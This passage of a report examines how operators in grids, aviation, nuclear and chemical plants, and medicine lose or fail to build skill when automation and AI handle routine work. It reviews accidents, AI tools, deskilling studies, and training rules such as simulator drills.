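However, the published findings mostly concern equipment and coordination. The panel found that telephone systems failed at distribution companies and power stations, that some black-start units were hard to start, and that uncontrollable solar generation disturbed the new islands. In a report dated 30 September 2026, Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, called the restoration "swift and effective". But it also found that nobody had ever tested the whole process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Some power stations in the restoration plans were unavailable on the day, so operators had to use others.

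The crews' ability to improvise counts in their favour, but it doesn't show how much they remembered, because nobody knows how long a freshly trained team would have taken with the same broken telephones and unavailable power stations. The panel recommended regular tests and joint training for restoration. Comparing crews' results before and after that training would be better evidence of skill than their performance in the blackout.

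### Where the aviation percentages come from

Five cases can't show how common each problem is, so people turn to larger collections of accidents. Figures from one collection have become part of the argument over the routine-failure trade-off. A critic of the 2002 Halden experiment wrote that, of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents documented by Valerie Gawron, 58 percent involved out-of-the-loop or awareness problems, 27 percent involved confusion about the automation, and 36 percent involved difficulty in directing it. Some cases fell into more than one group.

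The original, Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists the 26 cases but contains none of these percentages. The critic sorted the cases but did not publish each one's category, so nobody can check the sorting. Of 26 cases, 58 percent is 15 and 27 percent is 7, but no whole number of cases gives 36 percent (9 is 35 percent and 10 is 38), so at least one figure is wrong or uses a different total.

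Gawron labelled the cases as examples and took them from two sets of US Federal Aviation Administration material. They are not a random sample, and 24 of them date from 1972 to 1996. The list leaves out Air France 447. Automation plays only a slight role in some cases. For example, the entry for a Boeing 737 that overran a runway in Chicago in 2005 describes only the pilot's late use of reverse thrust.

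Classifying such cases also takes a lot of judgement. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, apparently because the crew had selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A reader could call that confusion about the automation, or poor awareness, because the crew did not notice how fast they were descending. Charles Billings, whose list of 15 mishaps Gawron reproduces, attributed the crash to inadequate feedback from the aircraft. Lost skill is not among the factors on his list, but most of those factors describe the design of the automation, so lost skill would not have fit there.

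The 2013 crash of an Asiana Boeing 777 at San Francisco could count towards all three of the critic's categories, and towards a fourth for inadequate skill. Investigators found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, and that the crew did not monitor the speed and were slow to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, poor documentation, fatigue and too little training in visual approaches.

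The 26 cases show that trained professionals lose track of automated aircraft outside the laboratory, sometimes fatally. The critic was right to raise this against anyone who regards the problem as an artefact of student experiments. But the cases can't establish the routine-failure trade-off, because testing it would require accident rates for comparable flights with more and less automation.

### Why a list of failures can't give the odds

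In a hypothetical set of 1,026 takeovers by pilots, 26 ended in an accident or incident and 1,000 ended well. Fifteen of the 26 bad outcomes involved an awareness problem. Whether awareness made a difference depends on how many of the successful takeovers also involved one, which cannot be learned from a list of the failures. If 100 did, then 13 percent of takeovers with an awareness problem ended badly, compared with 1.2 percent of the others, and awareness would matter a great deal. If 577 did, both rates would be about 2.5 percent, and awareness would make no difference.

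Investigators sometimes also study similar events that ended safely, which can change how an accident appears. The crew of Air France 447 did not carry out the memorised steps of the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The BEA examined 13 earlier flights on which crews of similar Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude. All 13 continued safely, although the flight data and the crews' accounts gave little sign that those pilots had carried out the steps. The omission therefore can't by itself explain why Air France 447 crashed and the others did not.

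Three Mile Island had a precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. After about twenty minutes, they worked out what had happened. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the event did no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wanted to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

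Hindsight also distorts investigations. The 2003 task force could put telephone calls to several companies on the same timeline as every line failure, which makes the warning signs look obvious, but FirstEnergy's operators received the calls one at a time, among routine business. Investigators at Milford Haven already knew which of the 275 alarms mattered. Memory is also unreliable. One Three Mile Island operator testified at one point that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing off the leaking valve, and at another that the crew had closed it off because they had run out of other things to try.

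Voluntary reports from pilots are limited because people can describe only what they noticed. In an FAA review that Gawron summarises, 28 percent of reports included incorrect settings and only 6 percent included lack of mode awareness. The reviewers suspected that the 6 percent figure was too low because "it is difficult to report what one is not aware of".

Skill decay is especially hard to detect in an investigation. To show that an operator's skill had declined, investigators need two scores on the task that went wrong, one from before the decline and one from shortly before the accident. They usually have only a training record and a licence check that the operator passed. None of the five investigations listed skill decay among its findings, but this is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

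Official investigators also work under legal and practical limits. The Iberian panel said its report did not assign liability, while Spain's regulator was pursuing cases against the grid company Red Eléctrica and several power companies. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists an expert from Red Eléctrica among the panel's members, though the panel's leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian companies that the blackout had not affected. The reasons for many generator disconnections remain unknown because nobody was recording enough data from small plants.

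### A takeover that worked

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The aircraft landed back at Singapore about an hour and three-quarters later, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated the failure as thoroughly as a crash and published its findings in *In-flight uncontained engine failure, Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013).

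The aircraft's monitoring system produced far more fault messages than the pilots could absorb at once, much like the alarms the operators faced at Milford Haven. Each message had its own procedure. The pilots held the aircraft near the airport and spent about 50 minutes working through the messages, checking whether each procedure made sense given the damage. When their software could not at first calculate a safe landing distance, they reviewed the figures they had entered and tried again. Before the approach, they tested how the damaged aircraft handled. The autopilot disconnected during the approach, and the captain flew the landing by hand.

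The crew had advantages that most operators lack. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three, because two were there for a check flight. The aircraft could also stay in the air while they worked. Neither this success nor the Air France 447 crash shows how a typical crew would have handled the same emergency.

The case does limit what can be concluded from the failures, because experienced people who had spent their careers with highly automated aircraft managed a flood of alarms, an unfamiliar combination of faults and a manual landing on the same day. They had time, enough people to divide the work, and mostly accurate instruments. The FirstEnergy operators had nearly as much time but did not know that they needed to act.

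## Observations of AI in use, in control rooms and elsewhere

Every accident described above involved conventional automation. By the end of 2026, companies had begun to use AI in and around control rooms, mostly in tools that summarise alarms, plans and procedures or recommend actions based on them. A few systems, mainly in chemical and gas plants, adjust the process themselves. The companies and laboratories behind these systems have so far published figures on the AI's performance, but not on how well people work without it.

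### Tools that advise grid operators

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for grid operators developed at a US national laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The assistant combines a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with a simulated copy of the grid for testing actions before anyone takes them. The laboratory has since added an alarm tool called SEA-IT.

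Slides by the laboratory's Ben Kroposki in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* show how the alarm tool is meant to work. An operator faced with a burst of alarms tells the tool to check them and run simulations. The tool reports that many substations have stopped sending measurements, and offers to restart the data link. It also reports overloaded lines and falling frequency, and offers to recalculate the power flows and change the output of generators. The operator answers yes or no to each proposal. Finally, the tool warns of a possible power shortage and brings up the relevant procedure.

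The operator makes the final decision, but the tool has already gathered and analysed the information and selected the response. An operator who only approves its proposals risks the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described, and would get little practice at deciding whether the missing measurements, the overloads and the falling frequency had a common cause.

In June 2026, the tool ran on the laboratory's own computers rather than in the cloud, which grid security rules don't currently allow. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists several obstacles to adoption, including a shortage of training data and extreme events that the AI has never encountered. The tool could therefore be least dependable in emergencies, when, according to Kroposki's slides, operators most need assistance. Neither presentation names a grid company that uses the tool on shift.

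*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes an AI assistant used every day at the California Independent System Operator, which coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the assistant, so this is a vendor's account.

The assistant helps staff to review requests for planned outages, in which power stations or lines are taken out of service. More than 700 requests arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, the software analyses over 500 of the next day's requests in less than eight minutes and flags anything unusual. It also monitors critical outages and issues alerts as conditions change. Human reviewers make the final decisions and can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

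This assistant does not handle faults, so operators respond to a tripped line as they did before. The assistant could still affect their readiness. People who spend hours reading outage requests learn which equipment is unavailable and why, and they may learn less from a summary. But the assistant also gives staff their first map of spare generating capacity, which could improve their awareness.

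At an industry panel in July 2026, someone asked how to test whether such a tool misses critical events. Part of the answer was that people provide a second line of defence. People can only do this if they can still find what the tool has missed. According to the American Public Power Association, the pilot was to evaluate how well the tool could analyse data and procedures and streamline outage management. Khuhro reports the time saved, but no results for reviewers working without the assistant.

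Other advisory tools are at earlier stages. The Electric Power Research Institute offers a free trial of aLLarMa, which ranks alarms and answers questions about them in plain English (EPRI (2026)). Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, an assistant that can run several kinds of grid analysis through conversation with the operator. In July 2026, PNNL (2026), another US national laboratory, announced that it would work with Amazon to evaluate AI tools for grid emergencies.

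### A chemical plant column run by AI

At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, AI now does a task that operators used to do by hand. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Neither simple controllers nor advanced process control could keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

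The control-systems company Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's data and used it to train an AI by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The AI then ran the valves by itself for 35 days in January and February 2022, without a manual takeover. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in 2023 and has now used it for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40 percent less steam than under manual control.

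When the weather or the incoming material changes, the AI adjusts the valves within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and automatic safety systems work independently of it. Staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* were not worried about the AI failing because they could stop it and go back to normal operation. But in normal operation, an operator used to adjust two valves every 15 minutes. An operator who joined after 2022 may never have done that in her ordinary work.

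During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They are now comfortable leaving it alone, and one staff member called it 100 percent reliable. Four years of good performance are a sound reason to trust the controller, but people in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments stopped checking under such conditions.

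Another employee thought people could pick up new know-how by watching the AI. That may be true for operators who once ran the valves themselves and can compare its choices with their own. Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by acting on it suggests that newcomers would learn less. The retirement of experienced staff was already a problem for ENEOS Materials before it adopted the AI, so the plant would have lost some manual skill anyway.

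All these accounts come from Yokogawa or from coverage it sponsored. They report steam use, product quality and workload, but no test of how well operators can now run the column by hand. Such a test should be fairly easy to set up, since the companies already have a simulator of the column and records of how people controlled it before 2022.

Yokogawa has since gone further at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents control the removal of acid gases (Yokogawa (2025)). Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the companies introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions.

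AI that acts on power grids seems to be less advanced. Shein (2026), in *Sandia Labs working to boost a resilient grid with AI*, reports that researchers have moved an AI voltage controller from computer simulation to the laboratory. A controller that handled only changes as fast as the Iberian collapse would take little useful practice away from operators, because they could not have responded in time. If it also handled slower changes, like those in the half hour before the collapse, operators would lose some of their ordinary work.

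| System | Use | Who responds to a routine fault or disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT and SEA-IT | Research tools | The operator, who accepts or rejects proposals |
| California ISO's assistant | Daily review of planned outages | Operators, as before |
| ENEOS Materials' column | Routine production | The AI, within fixed limits, unless operators switch it off |
| Fadhili gas plant | In operation since 2025 | The AI agents, with the existing safety functions in place |

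### Grid operators are getting busier

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Lund University in Sweden asked 16 people in the Nordic countries how they expected control rooms to change (Svensson, Osvalder and Borell, 2024, *Navigating the Future Control Room*). Eleven thought more automation could turn the operator into an observer, and six worried about how people would keep their skills and knowledge. Five of the participants in nuclear power discussed how future operators would first gain their knowledge, since most operators now work their way up from technician jobs in the plant.

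Eleven of the 16 experts worked in nuclear power and only three in grid operation, and fewer than half had ever been operators. Their answers were predictions, so they show that experts take the problem seriously but not that operators have already lost skill.

Grid operators described their present work differently. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) reports a questionnaire completed by 15 operators at Nordic transmission companies. Most said the grid had become less predictable, mainly because of renewable power. Wind power made it harder to match production to consumption, so the people responsible for balancing had more to monitor and found the work more stressful. Interviewed separately, a hydropower specialist said the work had probably "shifted from less monitoring to more action".

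In the journal version, *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) also conclude that operators are doing more active balancing. An operator who corrects imbalances all day has to follow the state of the grid and regularly practises predicting what her actions will do, so the usual picture of a bored operator watching a steady process doesn't fit these control rooms very well.

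But this practice may not last. The companies used to call on some of their reserve power by telephone, but software can now activate it automatically. The market has also moved from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, leaving less time for manual work. All 15 operators expected highly automated tools to become more common, and 12 thought such tools would make their work more efficient. One wondered whether operators would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh" or forget how to work without automation.

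A colleague also said that nobody could repeat the existing manual work every 15 minutes. If so, even an operator who remembered the old procedure perfectly might be unable to use it to run the new market. Practice would not be enough, and the company would need a simpler way to operate while the software was down.

The operators were not complacent about their tools. Nine of the 15 were dissatisfied with their support tools, and several complained of bugs or wrong answers. One analyst said that staff double-checked everything and would rather calculate once and trust the result. Unreliable software wastes time, but it also gives people a reason to keep checking, as the changeable software did in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments. Better tools could remove that reason before anyone has found another way to keep operators in practice.

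The fifteen respondents can't represent every Nordic control room. Svensson could not find out how many operators had received the questionnaire, and those who answered had different jobs. The operators who switch lines in and out of service reported no change in their tasks. The questionnaire also covered automation in general rather than AI specifically, and it measured opinions rather than ability.

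### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The closest measurement of what happens to experienced professionals' unaided work after AI is introduced comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The standard measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

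Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software was on some days and off others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the introduction and three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

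| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided detection was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), although the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and detection fell at all four clinics.

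However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, around the time the clinics introduced AI, and they used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records did not capture.

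The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Perhaps their skills had declined so much that the AI's help did not make up for the loss. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

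The five female doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the overall decline, with their detection rate falling from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 male doctors' rate fell by only 2.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues also found larger falls at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates. They acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by a more ordinary one.

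If the doctors really did get worse, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because they did 648 unaided examinations in the later period, only about a fifth fewer than before. A change in attention or habit is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker might search less thoroughly when working without it. That is closer to complacency than to skill decay, and more unaided examinations might not fix it, because these doctors were already doing nearly half their work without AI.

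van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that people shift their effort to other parts of a job when a tool reliably does one part. They argue that this is harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent or wrong, and they want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. In reply, the original researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

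A later Norwegian trial followed doctors with different levels of experience over time. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* gives the trial's measure as the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, reports that a prospective trial, apparently this one, found that doctors' skills neither improved nor declined, and it describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. The Polish result is therefore a good reason to measure unaided performance, but its figure of six percentage points is not a sound estimate of AI's effect on experts.

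### Learning to program with AI

The Polish doctors were already experts when they began using AI. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) instead studied professional software engineers learning a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Engineers with access to AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz than those without it, and they did not finish the task significantly faster.

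The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, so the average engineer with AI would have ranked at about the 23rd percentile of the group without it. The study assigned access to AI at random, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison like the Polish one. But it shows that engineers with AI learned less about the library, not that they lost programming skill they already had.

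In screen recordings, engineers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn more than those who delegated it to the AI. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the more engaged ones might have learned more however they used the AI.

Other experiments have found both gains and losses in later unaided performance. Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 people and found that access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of this gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials with 1,222 people, AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

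This suggests that a control-room tool that explains why a pump has tripped may teach a trainee more than one that only displays the correct response. None of these experiments tested that on operators, who have to apply their knowledge to a process they can't pause while they think.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), warns that experts may lose skills through extended use of AI, and that people who use it to learn a task may never develop the foundations of expertise. Either problem could leave someone unable to take over, but a company needs different evidence to detect each one and different training to correct it.

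Suppose the AI fails at the Yokkaichi distillation column and two operators have to control the valves by hand. One did this 32 times a shift until 2022, and the other joined in 2024. They might perform equally badly on the first attempt. If the retention experiments are a guide, the more experienced operator would probably recover within a few attempts. The newer operator would still need to learn how the column responds to each valve.

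Annual retests could miss the newer operator's skill gap, just as they could miss gaps in Bainbridge's later generations of operators. Testing against a fixed standard for running the column safely by hand would reveal the gap, even after the older operators had retired.

Refresher training is meant for operators who have already learned the skills. Newer operators who have always worked with AI need the kind of initial training their colleagues once got on the job, including ordinary adjustments and mistakes as well as emergencies. This will matter more as these newer operators make up a growing share of every crew.

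### What carries over to control rooms

The colonoscopy study is partly comparable to control-room work. Its subjects were experienced professionals doing their real jobs, and the researchers measured their performance with the AI switched off. Searching video for an adenoma is also somewhat like searching a list of alarms for the important one. Using an alarm tool that highlights important items could plausibly change how an operator searches when the tool is unavailable.

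Other features are very different from a takeover:

| | Colonoscopy study | Programming experiment | Control-room takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Marks suspicious areas | Helps with code | Recommends actions or controls the process |
| How often people work without it | Nearly half of examinations | In the quiz | Perhaps once in several years |
| Whether they know it is off | Yes, from the start | Yes, from the start | Not always |
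| What they have to catch up on | Nothing | Nothing | The current state of the process |

An operator could therefore do worse than the doctors or engineers, because she may go much longer without practice and may have to take over partway through an event. She may also do better, since she has colleagues, written procedures and regular simulator training. The medical and programming results can't show which of these differences matters more.

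No published study has measured control room operators' unaided performance before and after AI took over handling routine faults. The Lamar study of advanced process control comes closest in subject, but it tested students rather than operators, and its results are poorly documented. Gan and Gan reach a similar conclusion about the wider evidence. Unaided performance has weakened in medicine and aviation, but no study has isolated the effect of a change in practice on how many errors people later detect.

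A company could start to fill this gap the next time it introduces AI in stages, as Aramco did at Fadhili. It would test operators in a simulator before each stage and at intervals afterwards, both on tasks the AI had taken over and on tasks it had not. If performance fell only on the automated tasks, a general change such as a heavier workload would be unlikely to explain the drop. The company would also have to test new recruits separately, since they would have no earlier scores for comparison.

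## Practice rules, simulators and designs that need no takeover

US regulators already require reactor operators and airline pilots to show that they are in practice by doing their jobs regularly, rehearsing certain emergencies and passing tests. Most of these rules are older than AI, and they differ in what they count. For example, an operator can build up hours on shift by watching automation run the plant, so hours alone are weak evidence that she could take over from it.

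### What the rules count

Reactor operators face the most detailed requirements. Under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. This amounts to 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a plant tour and shift handovers, before resuming.

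These hours keep an operator familiar with the plant and its present condition, which should help her situation awareness. They don't guarantee any practice at taking over, because the reactor could run steadily at full power through all seven shifts.

Operators practise through requalification training, which they repeat in cycles of up to two years. The rules list 27 operations and faults, though not all apply to every reactor, and operators can use a simulator for any they don't perform at the plant. They must perform 12 of them every year, including a start-up, manual control of feedwater and a loss of feedwater, and the other 15 every two years. One of those 15, a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, is the closest item to a failed runback. No item covers the loss of diagnostic or procedure software.

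The list allows some flexibility. Senior operators get credit for directing a task that someone else carries out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also approve a plant's own programme, based on a systematic analysis of the job, as a replacement for the list. Such a programme could be an improvement if the analysis includes failures of newer software.

Operators must also pass a written examination and, every year, an operating test in which they demonstrate a sample of the required actions. The operating test is the best evidence of readiness that the rules produce. But operators taking the test expect something to go wrong, so it probably shows more about their skill than about whether they would notice a fault on a quiet night shift.

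These requirements may soon change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the operator licensing rules among those under revision. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the resulting proposal, announced in September, would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. Hale's summary does not mention the shift minimum. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

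Gan and Gan note that US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This rule counts practice at a task that pilots usually do by hand, but the minimum is low. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, who flew for a European airline, averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90. That is more than twice the US minimum, yet long-haul pilots were still less precise than their short-haul colleagues. Airlines also check pilots in simulators, so the landing rule is not the only safeguard.

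In North America, grid operators work under mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. They pass an exam to become certified, and normally renew the certificate by completing hours of approved training rather than taking another exam. The training standard, PER-005, requires a grid company to verify at least once that its operators can perform each critical task it assigns them, and to check again if the task changes. An operator might therefore never have to demonstrate an unchanged task again.

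The rules on restoring a grid after a blackout require more. Transmission operators must train in restoration every year, the regional coordinators above them run two drills or simulations a year, and power stations that can start without outside electricity must demonstrate that ability at least every three years. In Spain, by comparison, the regulator found after the 2025 blackout that nobody had ever tested the whole process. However, no company can rehearse a complete restoration on the real grid without first blacking it out.

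Refineries have no close equivalent, and US console operators don't need a federal licence as reactor operators do. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard requires refresher training in current operating procedures at least every three years, and employers must record how they confirmed that each worker understood it. But understanding a procedure is weak evidence that a worker can carry it out. In one of the Bochum experiments, written test scores did not predict which students could start the plant at the first attempt.

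| Operators | Time on shift | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | 56 or 60 hours a quarter | 27 listed operations and faults over two years, or an approved alternative | Operating test every year |
| US airline pilots | No minimum in the 90-day rule | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Regular simulator checks |
| North American grid operators | No comparable minimum | Hours of approved training, plus yearly restoration training | Examination for the certificate, and a check of each critical task at least once |
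| US refinery operators | No federal minimum | Refresher training every three years | Employer confirms understanding |

None of these rules specifically requires operators to show how well they diagnose a fault when software that normally diagnoses it is missing.

### Advice to fly by hand

Early in 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in training and normal flights. Later that year, a working group from government and industry also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

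Airlines did not have to follow this advice, and the FAA did not know how many had. In 2016, according to Gan and Gan, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA also could not easily find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether its advice had made any difference.

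Since then, simulator training has changed more than ordinary flying has. A rule the FAA published in November 2013 gave airlines until March 2019 to start training pilots in stalls, recovery from unusual attitudes, unreliable airspeed, and hand-flown departures and arrivals. The rule addresses a real gap, since neither copilot of Air France 447 had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. In 2022 the FAA issued new guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, which again encourages hand-flying. The guidance is advisory, and neither it nor the rule requires airlines to record how much their pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

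Airlines could collect this information fairly easily, because flight recorders show when the autopilot is on. Comparing it with simulator results over several years would show whether pilots who start hand-flying more become more precise. This comparison would also avoid the main weakness of Ebbatson's study, which tested each pilot only once.

More hand-flying would not fix every problem that Casner and colleagues found. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows a route from the flight management computer practises controlling the aircraft but does not practise working out where it is. The pilots in that study made their largest altitude errors when they had to navigate without the computer.

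### Turning the software off for practice

Refineries can do something similar by switching off advanced process control (APC). Dave Strobhar, whose centre commissioned the Lamar study, told Chemical Processing that some plants do this but that it can be "very expensive training". APC earns money by running a unit closer to its best settings, and the plant loses that money whenever operators take over.

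In the Lamar results, most of the students' loss of accuracy came in their second week under APC. If operators declined as quickly, a plant that used the usual week-long practice periods would have to switch APC off for about one week in three to avoid gaps of more than two weeks. Strobhar suggested practising for an hour in a shift instead. With 12-hour shifts, an hour in every shift would add up to one week without APC in every twelve. It would also give every crew regular practice, whereas a crew on its days off could miss most of a practice week.

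No published figures show what manual practice costs a refinery, but the AI-controlled column at Yokkaichi allows a rough estimate. Yokogawa reports that the column uses 40 percent less steam under AI than under manual control. An hour of manual control therefore uses about two-thirds more steam than an hour of AI control (1 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.67). Practising for one hour in every 12-hour shift would raise the column's total steam use by about 5.6 percent, and practising for one week in three would raise it by about 22 percent. These estimates assume that operators are still as efficient as they were before the AI was introduced, which is probably optimistic.

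An hour may also be too short on a slow column, where an operator could make an adjustment and hand control back before seeing its full effect. Supervisors will naturally choose a calm hour, so the operator gets the easiest practice. She also knows exactly when the software will stop and can study the unit beforehand. The exercise maintains her skill at moving valves, and perhaps her feel for the process, but does little to prepare her for an unexpected failure.

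Strobhar's centre also planned to test cheaper options, including simulators, short videos or questions sent to operators during their shifts, and APC displays designed more for operators than for engineers. The Bochum refresher experiments support hands-on practice most strongly, so a simulator seems likely to work better than a video for tasks that operators must perform quickly.

### Leaving some faults to people

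A company could instead leave certain routine faults to operators. They would then practice the whole job, from noticing the problem to choosing a response, with real consequences. This also follows the advice of Onnasch and colleagues to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

The chosen faults have to occur often enough to provide practice and develop slowly enough for the operator to correct a mistake. They should also require the same kind of reasoning as the rare event. A slowly drifting temperature with several possible causes would be a good candidate, because the operator has to compare instruments and predict what an adjustment will do. Acknowledging a nuisance alarm would teach her almost nothing.

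Software could limit the damage from operators' mistakes by correcting a drifting level only if the operator has not done so before it reaches a safe limit. The plant would keep most of the protection of automation, and supervisors could track operators' performance by how often the software stepped in. But an operator who knows that the software will catch her mistakes may check less carefully, as people did in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments with software whose reliability stayed constant, so supervisors would have to treat each intervention as a fault the operator missed.

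This approach has limits where the volume of work has grown beyond what people can handle, as it may have in Nordic grid balancing. Companies in that position need simulators, or a simpler manual procedure for when software is down.

### Drills with unfamiliar faults, and without the AI

A simulator lets operators practise faults that a company would never allow on the real plant. It can also replace some of the learning that used to come from daily work. Gan and Gan point to medical education, where simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They add that someone must still check, for each task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases that people used to meet at work.

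Many drills cover too narrow a range of scenarios. An operator who has rehearsed the same loss of feedwater six times may recognise it from the first two alarms and start the right procedure without diagnosing the fault. This may be why, in Casner and colleagues' study, pilots whose training had included puzzling readings handled instrument faults no better than pilots whose training had not.

Instructors can vary a drill without simulating an unlikely disaster. They can combine two ordinary faults, make an instrument drift instead of failing outright, or start the exercise with a pump already out for maintenance. They can also run a scenario in which the automation is right and the best response is to leave it alone, a situation the operators at Three Mile Island needed to recognise. Some exercises should contain no serious fault, or crews will learn that every odd reading in the simulator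 means trouble.

The simulator must be able to reproduce the chosen faults. Three Mile Island's operators trained on one that could not have reproduced their accident. US rules now require a simulator used for requalification tests to reproduce the plant's operating characteristics accurately. An AI tool is harder to match because its supplier may update it several times between drills. A company would need to run the same version in the simulator as in the control room and have a way to make it fail.

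Testing operators with the AI unavailable is the most direct way to find out what they can do without it. If the instructor announces that the tool is off, the drill mainly measures skill. If the tool stops updating without warning, the drill also tests whether anyone notices. FirstEnergy's operators did not notice when their alarms stopped. If the tool gives plausible but wrong advice, the drill tests whether operators understand its limits. A company that ran only announced drills could overestimate its crews' readiness.

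The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring such tests. According to Gan and Gan, it requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make them suitable for effective human oversight, including by helping people remember that they may trust the system too much. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, so it could cover some grid-control software but probably not an assistant that only summarises outage requests.

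The Act does not specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it. A company could formally meet the duty by giving a course and naming a supervisor. When passed in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as grid control, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check which date is in force before planning.

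### Shutting down instead of taking over

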